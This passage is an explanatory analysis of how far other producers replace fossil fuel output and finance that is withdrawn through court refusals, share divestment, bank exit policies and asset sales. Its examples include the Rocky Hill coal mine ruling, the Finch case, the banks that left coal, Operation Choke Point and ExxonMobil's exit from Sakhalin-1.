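### A coking coal mine in New South Wales

Steelmakers need coking coal for blast furnaces and have few substitutes for it, so a coking coal mine is a harder test for opponents of the replacement claim. Gloucester Resources wanted to open one at Rocky Hill, in a rural valley of New South Wales. State planners refused permission in 2017, and the company appealed. The barrister Josie Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7* stressed that this was an appeal on the merits, unlike many leading climate cases. The judge had to decide whether the mine should go ahead, not just whether the planners had reasoned properly.

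Brian Fisher, an expert for the company, argued that India and other industrialising countries would need the coal, and that if Australia didn't supply it, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He said emissions could then rise, because Australian mines work to higher environmental standards. His argument assumes an L of 1 and replacement coal that is worse than the original.

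In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the NSW Land and Environment Court refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine. He found no evidence about prices or alternative supplies to show that new foreign mines would replace it. He noted that India had introduced a coal tax and planned to expand renewable power, and that developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. That effect would work through influence rather than price and could lower L, but Preston had no more evidence that India or Indonesia would follow Australia than the company had that they would open a mine.

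Preston's answer to the claim about dirtier replacements is more awkward. Both sides' experts on coal demand agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet current and likely future demand, including demand for coal with Rocky Hill's properties. Preston therefore concluded that mining was unlikely to move abroad. But if those mines produced more because Rocky Hill didn't open, their coal would replace Rocky Hill's, and steelmakers would burn much the same amount.

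Preston nevertheless found that refusing the Rocky Hill mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. The mine's lifetime emissions would have been at least 37.8 million tons, including those from burning its coal. To calculate the net saving, he would have needed to know how much more coal other mines would produce if Rocky Hill were refused, and at what price. An approved mine that would run at full output either way would not replace any of Rocky Hill's coal. The evidence showed that other mines could meet demand, but not how much of their output depended on Rocky Hill being refused.

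The NSW Land and Environment Court also rejected the argument on principle. Preston reasoned that an unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable because another mine might cause the same harm. That answer to the moral claim would hold even if L were exactly 1. He also wrote that the mine's visual, planning and social effects alone justified refusal and that climate change was a further reason, so the outcome didn't depend on an estimate of replacement.

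The reasoning in Rocky Hill also influenced a later coal decision. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, the state's Independent Planning Commission relied on similar climate arguments when it refused the large Bylong coal project in September 2019.

### Whether burning the oil is an effect of drilling

Whether others would supply the fuel anyway matters only if the emissions from burning it count. Surrey County Council, in southern England, granted permission to expand oil production at Horse Hill, with six wells operating over 20 years. The project's environmental assessment did not cover the climate effects of burning the oil. Sarah Finch challenged the permission on behalf of the Weald Action Group, a local campaign, in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council*, which reached the UK Supreme Court.

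In June 2024 the court ruled in her favour. Lord Leggatt, Lord Kitchin and Lady Rose formed the majority (Landmark Chambers, *Downstream from Finch*). They treated what counts as an effect of a project as a question of causation. Leggatt found that extracting the oil was necessary and sufficient for the emissions, since both sides accepted that people would inevitably burn at least a substantial part of it (Solicitors Journal, *Making sense of the decision in Finch*).

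"Necessary" here refers to this particular oil. Nobody can burn Horse Hill's oil if it stays underground, but a driver in Surrey can still buy petrol made from other oil. Counting all the emissions from Horse Hill's oil is therefore compatible with any value of L. To work out the effect on total world emissions, a planning authority would still have to estimate how much less other producers would pump because of Horse Hill.

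The ruling was also about what information must be disclosed, and it did not ban drilling. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, a planning authority may approve a project likely to cause significant harm if it reaches a reasoned conclusion about that harm and takes it into account. A developer can still try to show that other producers would replace its oil, but the public would first see an estimate of the emissions from burning that oil.

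### Who has to prove replacement

In the American cases, the challengers formally bore the burden of proof, and the judges were supposed to defer to the agency. The groups that opposed the Wyoming leases had given BLM no data to support their criticism of its replacement theory, but they still won because BLM needed some evidence for an assumption on which its decision depended. In practice, a challenger has to show a gap in the agency's evidence but does not have to prove the right replacement rate.

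Neither court deferred to the agency's expertise. The Ninth Circuit held that BOEM's expertise was in managing energy leases, not in the economics of greenhouse gas emissions. The Tenth Circuit doubted that BLM's expertise covered the coal market, and found no analysis to which it could defer in any case. An agency that documented its elasticities and tested other values would be in a much stronger position, even if it concluded that L was high.

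At Rocky Hill, the mining company had to support its claim with evidence, and Preston rejected the claim partly because there was "no certainty" that foreign mines would replace the coal. That test of fact is too strict, because nobody can be certain how investors will react when a mine is refused. A replacement rate of 0.6 would matter even if nobody could identify the mine that would expand. Preston's ruling gives other mines' emissions little weight because they are uncertain, while the emissions of the proposed mine are definite.

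Governments have failed with a similar argument when defending weak climate targets. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut emissions faster. The state warned that companies would move production to countries with looser rules. As the NSW Land and Environment Court recounts, the Hague Court of Appeal held in 2018 that the state had not substantiated this risk. The Dutch judges also worried that if the state's broader defence succeeded, every country could excuse itself by pointing to others' inaction.

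A court can reject an agency's assumption that L is 1 for lack of evidence, but the true figure might still be 0.6 or 0.9. The cases also aren't a representative sample, because environmental groups choose which approvals to challenge and have reason to choose the ones with the weakest analysis. The rulings therefore show that officials often asserted replacement without measuring it, but they don't show that replacement was small.

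### Where courts have allowed for replacement

Judges have been more willing to accept replacement as something to estimate than as a reason to ignore emissions. The clearest example is the Ninth Circuit's acceptance of BOEM's net comparison. In *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), which Preston summarised at Rocky Hill, another American court considered new gas pipelines to power stations in Florida. The gas might allow dirtier coal-fired plants to close, but the judges held that this possible reduction in emissions did not excuse the regulator from estimating the emissions from burning the gas.

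The same year, a judge ruled on a mine expansion in Montana. The federal mining regulator had counted the expansion's economic benefits but treated its emissions as having no effect, on the ground that other coal would be burned instead. The judge found this illogical, according to the NSW Land and Environment Court. If other mines would supply the same coal anyway, some of the expansion's jobs and revenue would also exist anyway, at those mines. Montana could still benefit, but an assessment that counts the benefits in full and the emissions as zero uses two different baselines.

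## Withdrawing money: selling shares and refusing loans

The mines and oil fields in these disputes needed money as well as permits. Investors and banks can withhold that money without government involvement, and the usual reply is that another investor will buy the shares or another bank will make the loan. For shares, this is true by definition, because every share sold must have a buyer. Divestment can still reduce output by changing the price buyers pay or by bringing in owners who want something different from the company.

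### From a sold share to a cancelled project

Suppose investors expect a share in an oil company to pay $5 a year indefinitely, and it trades at $50, a return of 10 percent. A pension fund sells its shares. Other investors already own as many shares as they want at $50, so the price has to drop before they will buy more. At $49.50, the same $5 is a return of 10.1 percent. Anyone putting new money into the company will now expect 10.1 percent too, since they could get it by buying existing shares, so the company's cost of capital has gone up.

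To raise $100 million, the company must now issue about 2.02 million shares instead of 2 million, which gives the new investors a larger part of future profits. A well that costs $100 million and pays $10.05 million a year is no longer worth drilling after the sale. The company therefore drills less and, over the years, produces less oil.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled a market in which some investors refuse to own polluters. The remaining investors each bear more of the polluting firms' risk, so they pay less for the shares.

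Selling shares can fail to reduce drilling. A company that pays for its wells out of profits doesn't need to issue shares, although a low share price may tempt it to buy back its own shares instead of drilling. Even if it drills less, other producers will replace more than half of the missing oil, according to the estimates for crude given earlier.

### How far the price has to fall

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated the effect by comparing two versions of a stock market. In one, all investors are alike and each holds a slice of every company. In the other, some investors refuse to hold "dirty" stocks, meaning those of companies that impose social or environmental costs, and everyone else has to hold more of them. The effect of divestment is approximately

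ΔR − ΔR* ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

where

- ΔR is the cost of capital of dirty companies minus that of clean companies when some investors divest, and ΔR* is the same difference when nobody does;
- MRP, the market risk premium, is the extra return that investors get for holding shares instead of a safe asset;
- V_D is the fraction of the stock market's value that dirty companies make up;
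- γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold dirty stocks;
- ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean stocks, which is 1 if they always move together.

The term γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of the divesters' wealth to everyone else's, which determines how much extra stock the others have to absorb. The last term, 1 − ρ², is the part of the dirty stocks' ups and downs that clean stocks don't share. If the two kinds of stock always rose and fell together, investors could swap one for the other without taking on new risk, so they would need no discount. The formula also assumes that dirty stocks are about as volatile as the market as a whole.

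For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen set the market risk premium at its historical 6 percent. They counted as clean the companies in the FTSE4Good US index, which selects companies for their social and environmental record, and as dirty the other companies in the broader FTSE US index. Dirty companies made up 27 percent of market value, and the correlation was 0.93 over five years. Socially conscious funds held about 2 percent of mutual fund assets. The calculation is

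6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%.

That is about 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44, and the difference comes from rounding. On a $1 billion project, 0.44 basis points raises the return investors require by $44,000 a year, which would stop only projects that were barely worth doing.

The first three results in the table are Berk and van Binsbergen's. The last two apply their formula to other inputs, which gives larger numbers.

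| Wealth that refuses dirty stocks (γ) | Dirty share of the market (V_D) | Correlation (ρ) | Effect in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| 33% | 18% | 0.80 | about 19 |
| 82% | 27% | 0.93 | about 100 |

The 18 percent figure uses a narrower definition of dirty stocks, counting only those that no socially conscious mutual fund holds. The 33 percent figure is the highest estimate of socially conscious wealth and comes from industry groups that promote this kind of investing. It is probably too high for this formula, which assumes that divesters hold no dirty stocks. *Green Tilts* (Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2023) found that American investors who moved away from polluters typically sold only part of their holdings. The largest institutions shifted towards greener stocks while smaller institutions and households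 shifted towards dirtier ones, so the ownership data show replacement.

The last row shows why Berk and van Binsbergen often say that divesters would need more than 80 percent of the market to make a significant difference, by which they mean raising the cost of capital by about one percentage point. A smaller rise would still stop some projects. If the cost of capital rose by 10.6 basis points, a company that had required a 10 percent return would turn down a project returning 10.1 percent.

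Shares in a single industry, such as coal, move less closely with the rest of the market, which could give a campaign against that industry more leverage, but there are fewer shares for other investors to absorb. If an industry made up 2 percent of the market, had a correlation of 0.5 with the rest, and were twice as volatile, the full formula would give about 0.7 basis points at 2 percent participation.

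### Testing the prediction on an index

Berk and van Binsbergen tested the model on companies that entered or left the FTSE4Good index between 2002 and 2021. Funds that track the index buy a company's shares when it joins and sell them when it leaves. If divestment mattered much, share prices should jump on entry and fall on exit.

On average, joining raised a company's share price by 24 basis points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding change in the cost of capital is much smaller, because a share's price reflects many years of future returns. If a one-percentage-point rise in the cost of capital lowers the price by about 20 percent, a 24-basis-point rise in the price corresponds to a fall of roughly one basis point in the cost of capital. Average returns on clean and dirty stocks also hardly differed, though Berk and van Binsbergen found that this estimate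 was imprecise and changed sign between versions of the test.

The test is evidence that divestment has a small effect at its present scale. It can't show what would happen if far more investors took part, because little money follows the index. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the largest fund tracking the index managed $12 billion, in a stock market worth about $50 trillion.

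Critics can also question the model's assumption that buyers readily take any share offering a slightly better return for its risk. Real buyers may be slower, since an index fund doesn't buy more of a company because its price has dropped, and a pension fund may have rules that fix its mix of assets. If many investors behave this way, the price has to fall further before someone buys the divested shares, and the formula understates the effect. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites evidence that demand for shares does behave this way, but the measured effects are small. When one large socially responsible investor announced that it was selling its shares in a group of companies, their prices fell only a little. A review the paper cites found almost no effect on listed shares beyond the very short term, though it found larger effects in other kinds of assets.

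### Companies that investors have shunned for decades

Tobacco has a longer record than FTSE4Good. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) studied shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Pension plans and similar institutions, which face social pressure over what they own, held fewer of these shares than mutual funds and hedge funds. Fewer analysts followed the shares, and their expected returns were higher than those of comparable companies. NYU Stern's *New Study Finds That Investors Gain 2.5% a Year by Investing in "Sin" Stocks* put the difference at 2.5 percent a year from 1926 to 2006, after adjusting for risk.

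That 2.5 percent is more than 500 times Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.44 basis points. Within their model, widespread avoidance doesn't explain the gap. Even if sin stocks made up a tenth of the market and had a correlation of only 0.8 with the rest, the formula would give 2.5 percent only if investors with more than 90 percent of all wealth refused to hold them.

So either the model leaves out something important or the high returns have another cause. Companies that few analysts follow may trade at a discount because buyers know less about them, and tobacco companies face lawsuits that food companies don't. Investors may also have earned higher returns than they required. If smokers kept buying cigarettes for longer than investors expected, tobacco shares would have done well even if the companies never paid more for capital. The study is the best evidence that shunning can have a financial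 cost, but it doesn't show how much of the 2.5 percent comes from shunning.

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known case of share divestment, and it had almost no effect on prices. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in companies with South African operations, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how markets reacted to the boycott. One of their tests measured price changes around ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). They found that neither pressure from legislators and shareholders nor companies' own decisions to leave had much discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with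 South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets.

Their explanation was that these companies did very little of their business in South Africa. That limits what the case can show about fossil fuels. Investors have little reason to reprice a multinational's shares when it leaves a country that provides 1 percent of its profits, but a coal miner that left coal would lose its main business. Tests of this kind also measure only how prices respond to surprises. If investors already expected a new law when Congress passed it, prices would have moved earlier.

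Welch later pointed to a harsher measure, the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which restricted trade, currency dealings and bank lending. He told an audience at UCLA that even then the Johannesburg stock exchange had shown no statistically significant change (Daily Bruin, 2014). One student who supported fossil fuel divestment replied that it was a political tool and not an economic one. Share prices can't test that claim, because a campaign might weaken a government's legitimacy or help to pass a law without moving any company's share price.

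### When costlier capital makes a polluter dirtier

In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) study how a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes, whether or not divestment is the cause. They call this the company's "impact elasticity". They found that dirty companies became considerably dirtier when finance got more expensive, while companies that were already clean barely improved when it got cheaper.

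One reason this could happen is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays back slowly. A cement maker short of funds may run an old kiln for another ten years instead of replacing it. Total pollution also depends on how much the company produces. If it makes less cement but emits more per ton, the two changes have opposite effects on the total.

Hartzmark and Shue also object to judging companies by percentage cuts in emissions. An insurer that emits 100 tons a year and halves that eliminates 50 tons. A cement maker that emits a million tons and cuts 1 percent eliminates 10,000, but an investor who ranks companies by percentage cuts will reward the insurer.

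This finding and the 0.44 basis points can't both be strong objections to selling shares, because if sales hardly change a polluter's cost of capital, they hardly make the polluter dirtier either. The finding is more worrying for withdrawals that do make finance harder to get, as refusing bank loans can.

### Why a refused loan can be harder to replace

A company isn't a party to the sale of its existing shares, but a bank that refuses a loan withholds money the company was about to spend. Even so, Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing to fund a profitable project changes much, because plenty of other investors would step in. They think an investor can do more by funding worthwhile projects that nobody else would fund. Their doubt applies the claim of perfect substitution to new money, and whether it is justified depends on how easily a borrower can change lenders.

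Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a listed share in seconds, relying on published accounts. A loan for a coal mine needs banks that can lend hundreds of millions of dollars, know the region, and can judge the geology and the sales contracts. A bank that has lent to the company for years knows things about it that outsiders can't easily check. A new bank has to gather that information from scratch, and it may wonder why the old one left. These obstacles can leave a borrower unable to replace its lender even when many banks are still lending. Loans also matter to private companies, which have no listed shares to divest.

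Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, argue that coal is the industry most likely to be hurt when banks refuse to finance it. Its mines and power plants are expensive, run for decades, and rely heavily on bank loans and on bonds that banks help to sell. A refusal does much less harm to a company that can pay for its investments out of profits.

### The banks that left coal

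Green and Vallee collected 126 policy statements on coal that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously supplied about 60 percent of the coal industry's debt finance. Green and Vallee scored each statement from 0 to 1 by the share of possible coal financing it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG, which had stopped financing new coal power plants and mountaintop mining projects, scored 0.14. Barclays, which also ruled out new mines and was phasing out lending to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal, scored 0.93.

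Among banks that had a coal policy, one whose policy scored a standard deviation stricter (a typical gap between banks) provided 19 to 24 percent less coal financing after 2015. To check that this wasn't because the coal companies wanted less money, Green and Vallee compared different banks' dealings with the same company in the same year, and the stricter banks still provided less.

They then asked whether the companies found the money elsewhere. For 486 coal companies, which together mine about three-quarters of the world's coal, they listed the banks each had used between 2009 and 2013, before the exit policies began. A company was more exposed if its banks later adopted strict policies. They compared companies of similar size in the same country, so a national carbon tax or a fall in the price of gas would usually affect both the more exposed and the less exposed companies.

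A company one standard deviation more exposed raised about 20 percent less debt a year. Green and Vallee found no sign that it formed relationships with banks still financing coal, or issued new shares, to make up the difference. Debt fell most at small companies, miners, and companies that did little besides coal. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, said the company was "really well supported" by its banks. By 2023 he said coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

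The 20 percent figure combines the effect on whether companies borrowed with the effect on how much they borrowed. Exposed companies were 3.2 percentage points less likely to raise any debt in a given year, a drop of 5.6 percent from the usual rate. Those that did borrow raised about as much as before, as far as the data could show. If that is right, total borrowing fell by closer to 6 percent than 20. The higher figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of one plus the amount borrowed, which can include years of zero borrowing but can give a percentage that depends on the units of measurement. The evidence that borrowing fell is stronger, because the long-term debt on exposed companies' balance sheets also shrank.

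Green and Vallee found that after 2015, an owner one standard deviation more exposed was 41 percent more likely to retire a given coal power plant in any year, though exposure had made no difference to closures before then. Among the 396 plants in the United States, the European Union and Australia for which they had emissions data, those with exposed owners emitted less even while they stayed open.

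The link between reduced borrowing and closures is weaker than these results suggest. Borrowing fell mainly among mining companies, but the facilities that closed were power plants. Green and Vallee attribute this to power companies still being able to borrow for non-coal projects, which most exit policies allow. If so, the policies may still have had an effect, by changing how power companies spent their money rather than how much they had.

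The working paper estimated that the policies had cut coal plants' emissions by about one gigaton of carbon dioxide between 2015 and 2021. This was an upper limit, because other power stations would have to replace the lost electricity. Coal emits nearly twice as much as the average power source, so accounting for the replacement would roughly halve the reduction. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives a reduction of 0.62 gigaton for energy production as a whole, about as much as burning the coal from the two Wyoming mines in the BLM case released in 20 months.

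Even the lower figure may be too high, because it comes from comparing companies in the same country. Suppose an exposed company shuts a coal plant and a less exposed rival nearby runs its own for longer to meet demand. In the comparison, the whole difference between them would count as an effect of the banks' exit, although part of the coal burning has only moved to the rival. The more the rival's output rises, the larger the overstatement. Green and Vallee's evidence is much stronger on whether other lenders replace the banks' money than on whether other plants replace the lost electricity.

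Earlier policies had achieved less. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) examines banks that had promised to limit lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. On average, neither the lending nor the mining changed meaningfully. Larger banks and those under media pressure cut their lending more, but the overall pattern suggested that many banks had made the promise for the sake of their image, and these banks withdrew little lending for others to replace.

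### Operation Choke Point

Operation Choke Point gave researchers an unusually clean test of whether borrowers can change banks. Under this initiative, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop customers in legal but disfavoured industries, including firearms, ammunition, tobacco, pornography, escort services and online gambling. It sent 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors between February and August of that year. The department ended the programme in 2017, after members of Congress protested that regulators had intimidated the banks.

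In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) identified which banks the department had targeted, and when. The targeted banks were much like the others in size, profits and lending to these industries, so the choice seems to have been close to random. That makes the test cleaner than the coal study, where banks chose their own policies. The researchers used confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million from large banks between 2012 and 2016, covering 5,670 companies in the affected industries. They compared companies that borrowed from targeted banks with companies of similar size, in the same industry and state, that borrowed from banks the department had not yet targeted or never targeted.

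The targeted banks did as the department wanted. They cut the credit they offered these companies by 4.6 percent on average, and by 9.5 percent for companies with less than $250 million in assets, but made no significant cut for large companies. They also closed accounts, asked for collateral more often, and shortened loans to the smaller companies by about two months.

But the companies opened accounts on similar terms at banks that the department had left alone. For the average company, total credit didn't change significantly, and neither did profits or investment. In money terms, the replacement rate was close to 1. Small companies that already had heavy debts did lose a modest amount of credit overall. Some large, profitable companies ended up with more credit than before, perhaps because they had arranged extra loans in case their banks dropped them.

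The coal and Choke Point studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Banks with coal policies had supplied most of the industry's debt, whereas the Justice Department reached only some banks and left many competitors free to lend. Billy Xu, one of the researchers, compared the initiative to turning off only some of the taps, according to the University of Rochester. The amounts also differed, and a 4.6 percent cut is easier to replace than a lender that withdraws from a project needing hundreds of millions of dollars. Credit was also plentiful during Choke Point, so a bank with money to lend had reason to welcome a gun dealer with a good repayment record.

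The owner of a coal power plant can also close it and borrow for a gas plant or a wind farm instead, so even mild pressure from its bank may change its plans. An ammunition maker has no obvious cleaner version of its business to move into.

Neither study shows which of these differences mattered most. Sachdeva and colleagues caution that the outcome might have been the same if the department had targeted every regulated bank, because private credit funds and foreign banks could have lent instead. Coal companies could have turned to the same lenders. Green and Vallee's transaction data would miss some private loans, but the fall in debt on the companies' balance sheets suggests that such loans didn't replace the lost lending.

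### Selling compared with staying and voting

An investor who wants a company to pollute less can also keep the shares and vote. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compared selling with voting in a model, and their conclusion in favour of voting depends on several premises.

Each company can stay dirty and cause harm worth h, or pay a fixed cost d to become clean. Society gains from the cleanup if h is larger than d. The harm is spread so thinly across the world that purely selfish investors would never act.

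The model then assumes that some investors give a little weight to other people's welfare. The weight, λ, runs from 0 for someone who cares only about themselves to 1 for someone who counts others' welfare as much as their own. These investors care about the results of their choices, so the model doesn't cover an investor who simply doesn't want to own a polluter, whatever difference it makes.

Next, shareholders get a binding vote on cleaning up, and each holds only a tiny part of each company. Suppose a company's pollution does $100 million of harm and would cost $40 million to stop. Cleaning up would cost a shareholder who owns a millionth of the company $40, while everyone together would gain a net $60 million. Any shareholder who gives others' welfare even a millionth of the weight of their own will vote yes. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voting gives the best result for society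 if most shareholders are slightly socially responsible, but achieves nothing if most are entirely selfish.

Selling requires much more of investors. Sales have to lower the share price enough that managers find it cheaper to clean up, and selfish investors weaken the effect by buying the shares. Each seller bears a private cost for a small influence on the price, so only investors with a high λ will sell. If even the most responsible investors wouldn't pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, nobody sells and no company changes. When enough investors sell, they may push a company into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents, because investors' willingness to sell depends only loosely on whether the clean-up is worthwhile. Broccardo and colleagues also assume that investors know who has sold and can commit to staying out. Without that assumption, selling works even less well.

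If most shareholders are selfish, selling is more effective than keeping the shares and voting, although neither strategy generally gets the best result. The comparison therefore depends on who the other shareholders are. Knowledge at Wharton quotes van Binsbergen arguing for buying into a company where 49 percent of votes already favour a green proposal, since a buyer of a little more than 1 percent could then swing the vote. The same purchase would not change the result at a company where 10 percent favour the proposal.

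Several of the model's assumptions favor voting. Real shareholder votes are often advisory, and no small investor has a reason to pay for putting forward a proposal. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that mutual funds might do so to attract customers. They report that 20 percent of environmental and social proposals won majority support in the 2021 season, up from 3 percent in 2016, though most still failed. The model also assumes that a company can become clean by paying a fixed cost and then stay in business. Shareholders of a company that only mines coal would have to vote to wind it down, and would lose far more.

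The best-known victory for shareholder voting is ambiguous as well. In June 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of three giant fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The fund promised shareholders long-term value, so the result is weak evidence of whether investors will vote for a cleaner company at their own expense.

Funds that keep their shares don't always use them to influence companies. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) found that socially responsible funds picked companies with lower pollution and better workplace safety but didn't significantly change how those companies behaved. They also found little evidence that the funds tried to do so through shareholder proposals. Investors who stay in such a fund to influence companies may therefore have no effect.

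Public pension funds seem to have had more effect. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. They found no evidence that these funds put forward more proposals or voted against directors more often, and suggest that managers may try to match what their shareholders want without being forced. If so, a pension fund that sells its shares to an indifferent buyer may cause the company to pollute more than if the fund had kept them. The results don't show how managers learn what a pension fund wants, and they may not apply to other investors, such as a private shareholder with a few hundred shares, who could sell without any manager noticing.

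## Selling or abandoning an operation: who takes it over

When a pension fund sells its oil shares, the company still owns the wells. The company can close a field or sell it, with very different effects on total output.

### Retired and released inputs

Producing oil takes a deposit, machinery, spare parts and skilled workers. A withdrawal retires an input if it takes the input out of use, and releases it if it leaves the input for others. Suppose a field produces 10,000 barrels a day. If the owner plugs the wells, the oil stays underground and any replacement has to come from elsewhere, at a higher price. By the estimates for crude given earlier, other producers would replace about 5,600 of the 10,000 barrels. If the owner sells the field, the buyer can pump all 10,000 from the same wells. The price doesn't have to rise, so nobody has a reason to use less oil, and L is 1.

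Many exits partly close an operation and partly pass it to others. A company that stops drilling in one country leaves the oil there but releases its hired rigs, which can then drill for someone else. Closure can also be temporary. If a field stands idle for a year, a new operator can later pump most of the oil that would have been produced, and only the oil that the shutdown makes impossible to recover stays in the ground for good.

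A company that wants to retire a field may not be able to. It may own only a minority stake, or the government may own the deposit and appoint another operator.

### Talisman in Sudan

In 1998 Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil producer, acquired a quarter of the Greater Nile Oil Project in Sudan, which was then in civil war. According to MEED's *Talisman completes Greater Nile sale*, the company admitted that it had come under heavy pressure from the United States and human rights groups. It sold the stake to ONGC Videsh, the overseas arm of India's state oil company, and the sale closed on 12 March 2003 (Talisman Energy, *Talisman Completes Sale of Sudan Assets*, 2003).

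When the two companies agreed the deal in October 2002, the project produced about 240,000 barrels a day, according to Al Bawaba's *Talisman sells off Sudan oil assets for $758 million*. Two weeks after the sale closed, Oil & Gas Journal's *Talisman closes on sale of GNOP stake to ONGC unit* (2003) put it at 250,000. These figures show that the change of owner didn't interrupt production. They are round and cover only a few months, so they can't show whether the new owner later invested more or less than Talisman would have.

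The field's operation depended little on Talisman staying. The state oil companies of China and Malaysia together held 70 percent of the project and remained in it, so ONGC Videsh didn't have to operate a Sudanese oil field alone.

Talisman also had other possible buyers. Its partners had the right to buy the stake before any outsider, and MEED reported that they held up the sale by threatening to use that right. Sudan's government objected because it didn't want the existing foreign partners to own more. If ONGC Videsh had dropped out, the stake would probably have gone to a Chinese or Malaysian company instead.

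The price is further evidence that the oil was expected to keep flowing. Talisman Energy received about $771 million, including interest, for its quarter of the field, and a buyer planning to shut the field would not have paid that much. In the Press Information Bureau's *ONGC Videsh Takes Over 25% Equity in the Sudanese Oil Field* (2003), India's petroleum minister called the purchase a step towards oil security. According to an answer given to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, the first cargo from India's share, about 600,000 barrels, went to an Indian refinery.

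The campaign therefore removed Talisman but did not reduce Sudan's oil revenue. It may also have left the campaigners with less influence. Talisman, a listed Canadian company, had given way to American pressure, but a state company buying oil for national security had less reason to.

### ExxonMobil and Sakhalin-1

Sakhalin-1 lies off Russia's Pacific coast. Until 2022 ExxonMobil operated it with a 30 percent stake. The Japanese consortium SODECO also held 30 percent, and ONGC and Russia's state-controlled Rosneft held 20 percent each. The project was technically demanding. It set world records in extended-reach drilling, in which a well runs far sideways to reach distant oil, according to JPT's *ExxonMobil Declares Force Majeure on Sakhalin-1, Writes Off $3.4 Billion in Q1*.

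On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, ExxonMobil said it would stop operating the project. In late April it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. Output had averaged about 182,000 barrels a day in 2021. S&P Global, citing a Rosneft statement, reported that output began to fall on 26 April and had practically ceased by 15 May. Russian deputy prime minister Yury Trutnev said it fell from 220,000 barrels a day to 10,000, according to Caspian Barrel.

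In October the Russian government appointed a Rosneft affiliate as the new operator (Enerdata, *Russia forces ExxonMobil to exit the Sakhalin-1 oil and gas field*). The following January an industry source said production had recovered to between 140,000 and 150,000 barrels a day, about 65 percent of capacity (Verma 2023, *Russia's Sakhalin-1 near full oil output after Exxon exit*). By May 2023 it was back at its plateau of about 200,000, according to an ONGC presentation (Jadhav and Verma, *Russia's Sakhalin-1 oil output back at peak 200,000 bpd, ONGC says*).

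So L at the field was close to 0 for several months and close to 1 after a year. In September 2022 the regional governor expected output for the year to be 4.2 million tonnes, against a plan of 8.9 million (Reuters' *Russian governor* (2023)), a shortfall of about 34 million barrels, or roughly a third of the world's daily oil use. In February 2023 he said the regional budget would lose about 50 billion roubles ($660 million).

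Most of those barrels are still in the reservoir or have since been pumped out. Trutnev warned that the shutdown could leave a large amount of oil unrecoverable, and Rosneft's head, Igor Sechin, said it had damaged the conditions for developing the field, according to ROGTEC. If they are right, ExxonMobil's exit did leave some oil permanently in the ground. But neither gave a quantity, and both had reason to blame ExxonMobil while Russian prosecutors were pursuing it for allegedly unpaid taxes.

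The sequence of events suggests that the year's gap was only partly the time Rosneft needed to learn how to run a difficult field. Output remained stopped in August, when ExxonMobil was still the operator, and it reached 65 percent of capacity within about three months of the October decree. Western companies were also buying less Russian oil that spring, so some of the gap may reflect lost customers and a dispute over control.

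The conditions Russia later set for foreign partners are better evidence of missing skill. In August 2025 President Vladimir Putin decreed that foreign partners could receive stakes in the new operating company only if they met conditions that included signing contracts to supply foreign-made equipment and spare parts, and agreements on technical cooperation (Interfax's *Decree on Sakhalin-1 amended with conditions for foreign investors to obtain stake* (2025)). According to Interfax, a government order in September applied the conditions to SODECO and ONGC Videsh and didn't mention ExxonMobil. More than three years after the exit, the project still needed equipment and expertise that Russia couldn't easily buy or produce itself.

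It is hard to tell how much this is reducing oil output. Production fell by 9.8 percent in 2024, but the local administration blamed ageing fields and said it had been declining since 2020 (Gas Processing News' *Russia's Sakhalin LNG, oil and gas output down in 2024* (2025)). Some of that decline would have happened under ExxonMobil too. But new wells and specialist equipment matter most in old fields, so a lack of parts could steepen the decline for years without causing another sudden collapse.

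ExxonMobil's exit from Russia was expensive but permanently removed little oil from the market. The company first recorded a $3.4 billion charge, and Reuters later put the impairment on its Russian business at $4.6 billion.

### The carmakers that left Russia

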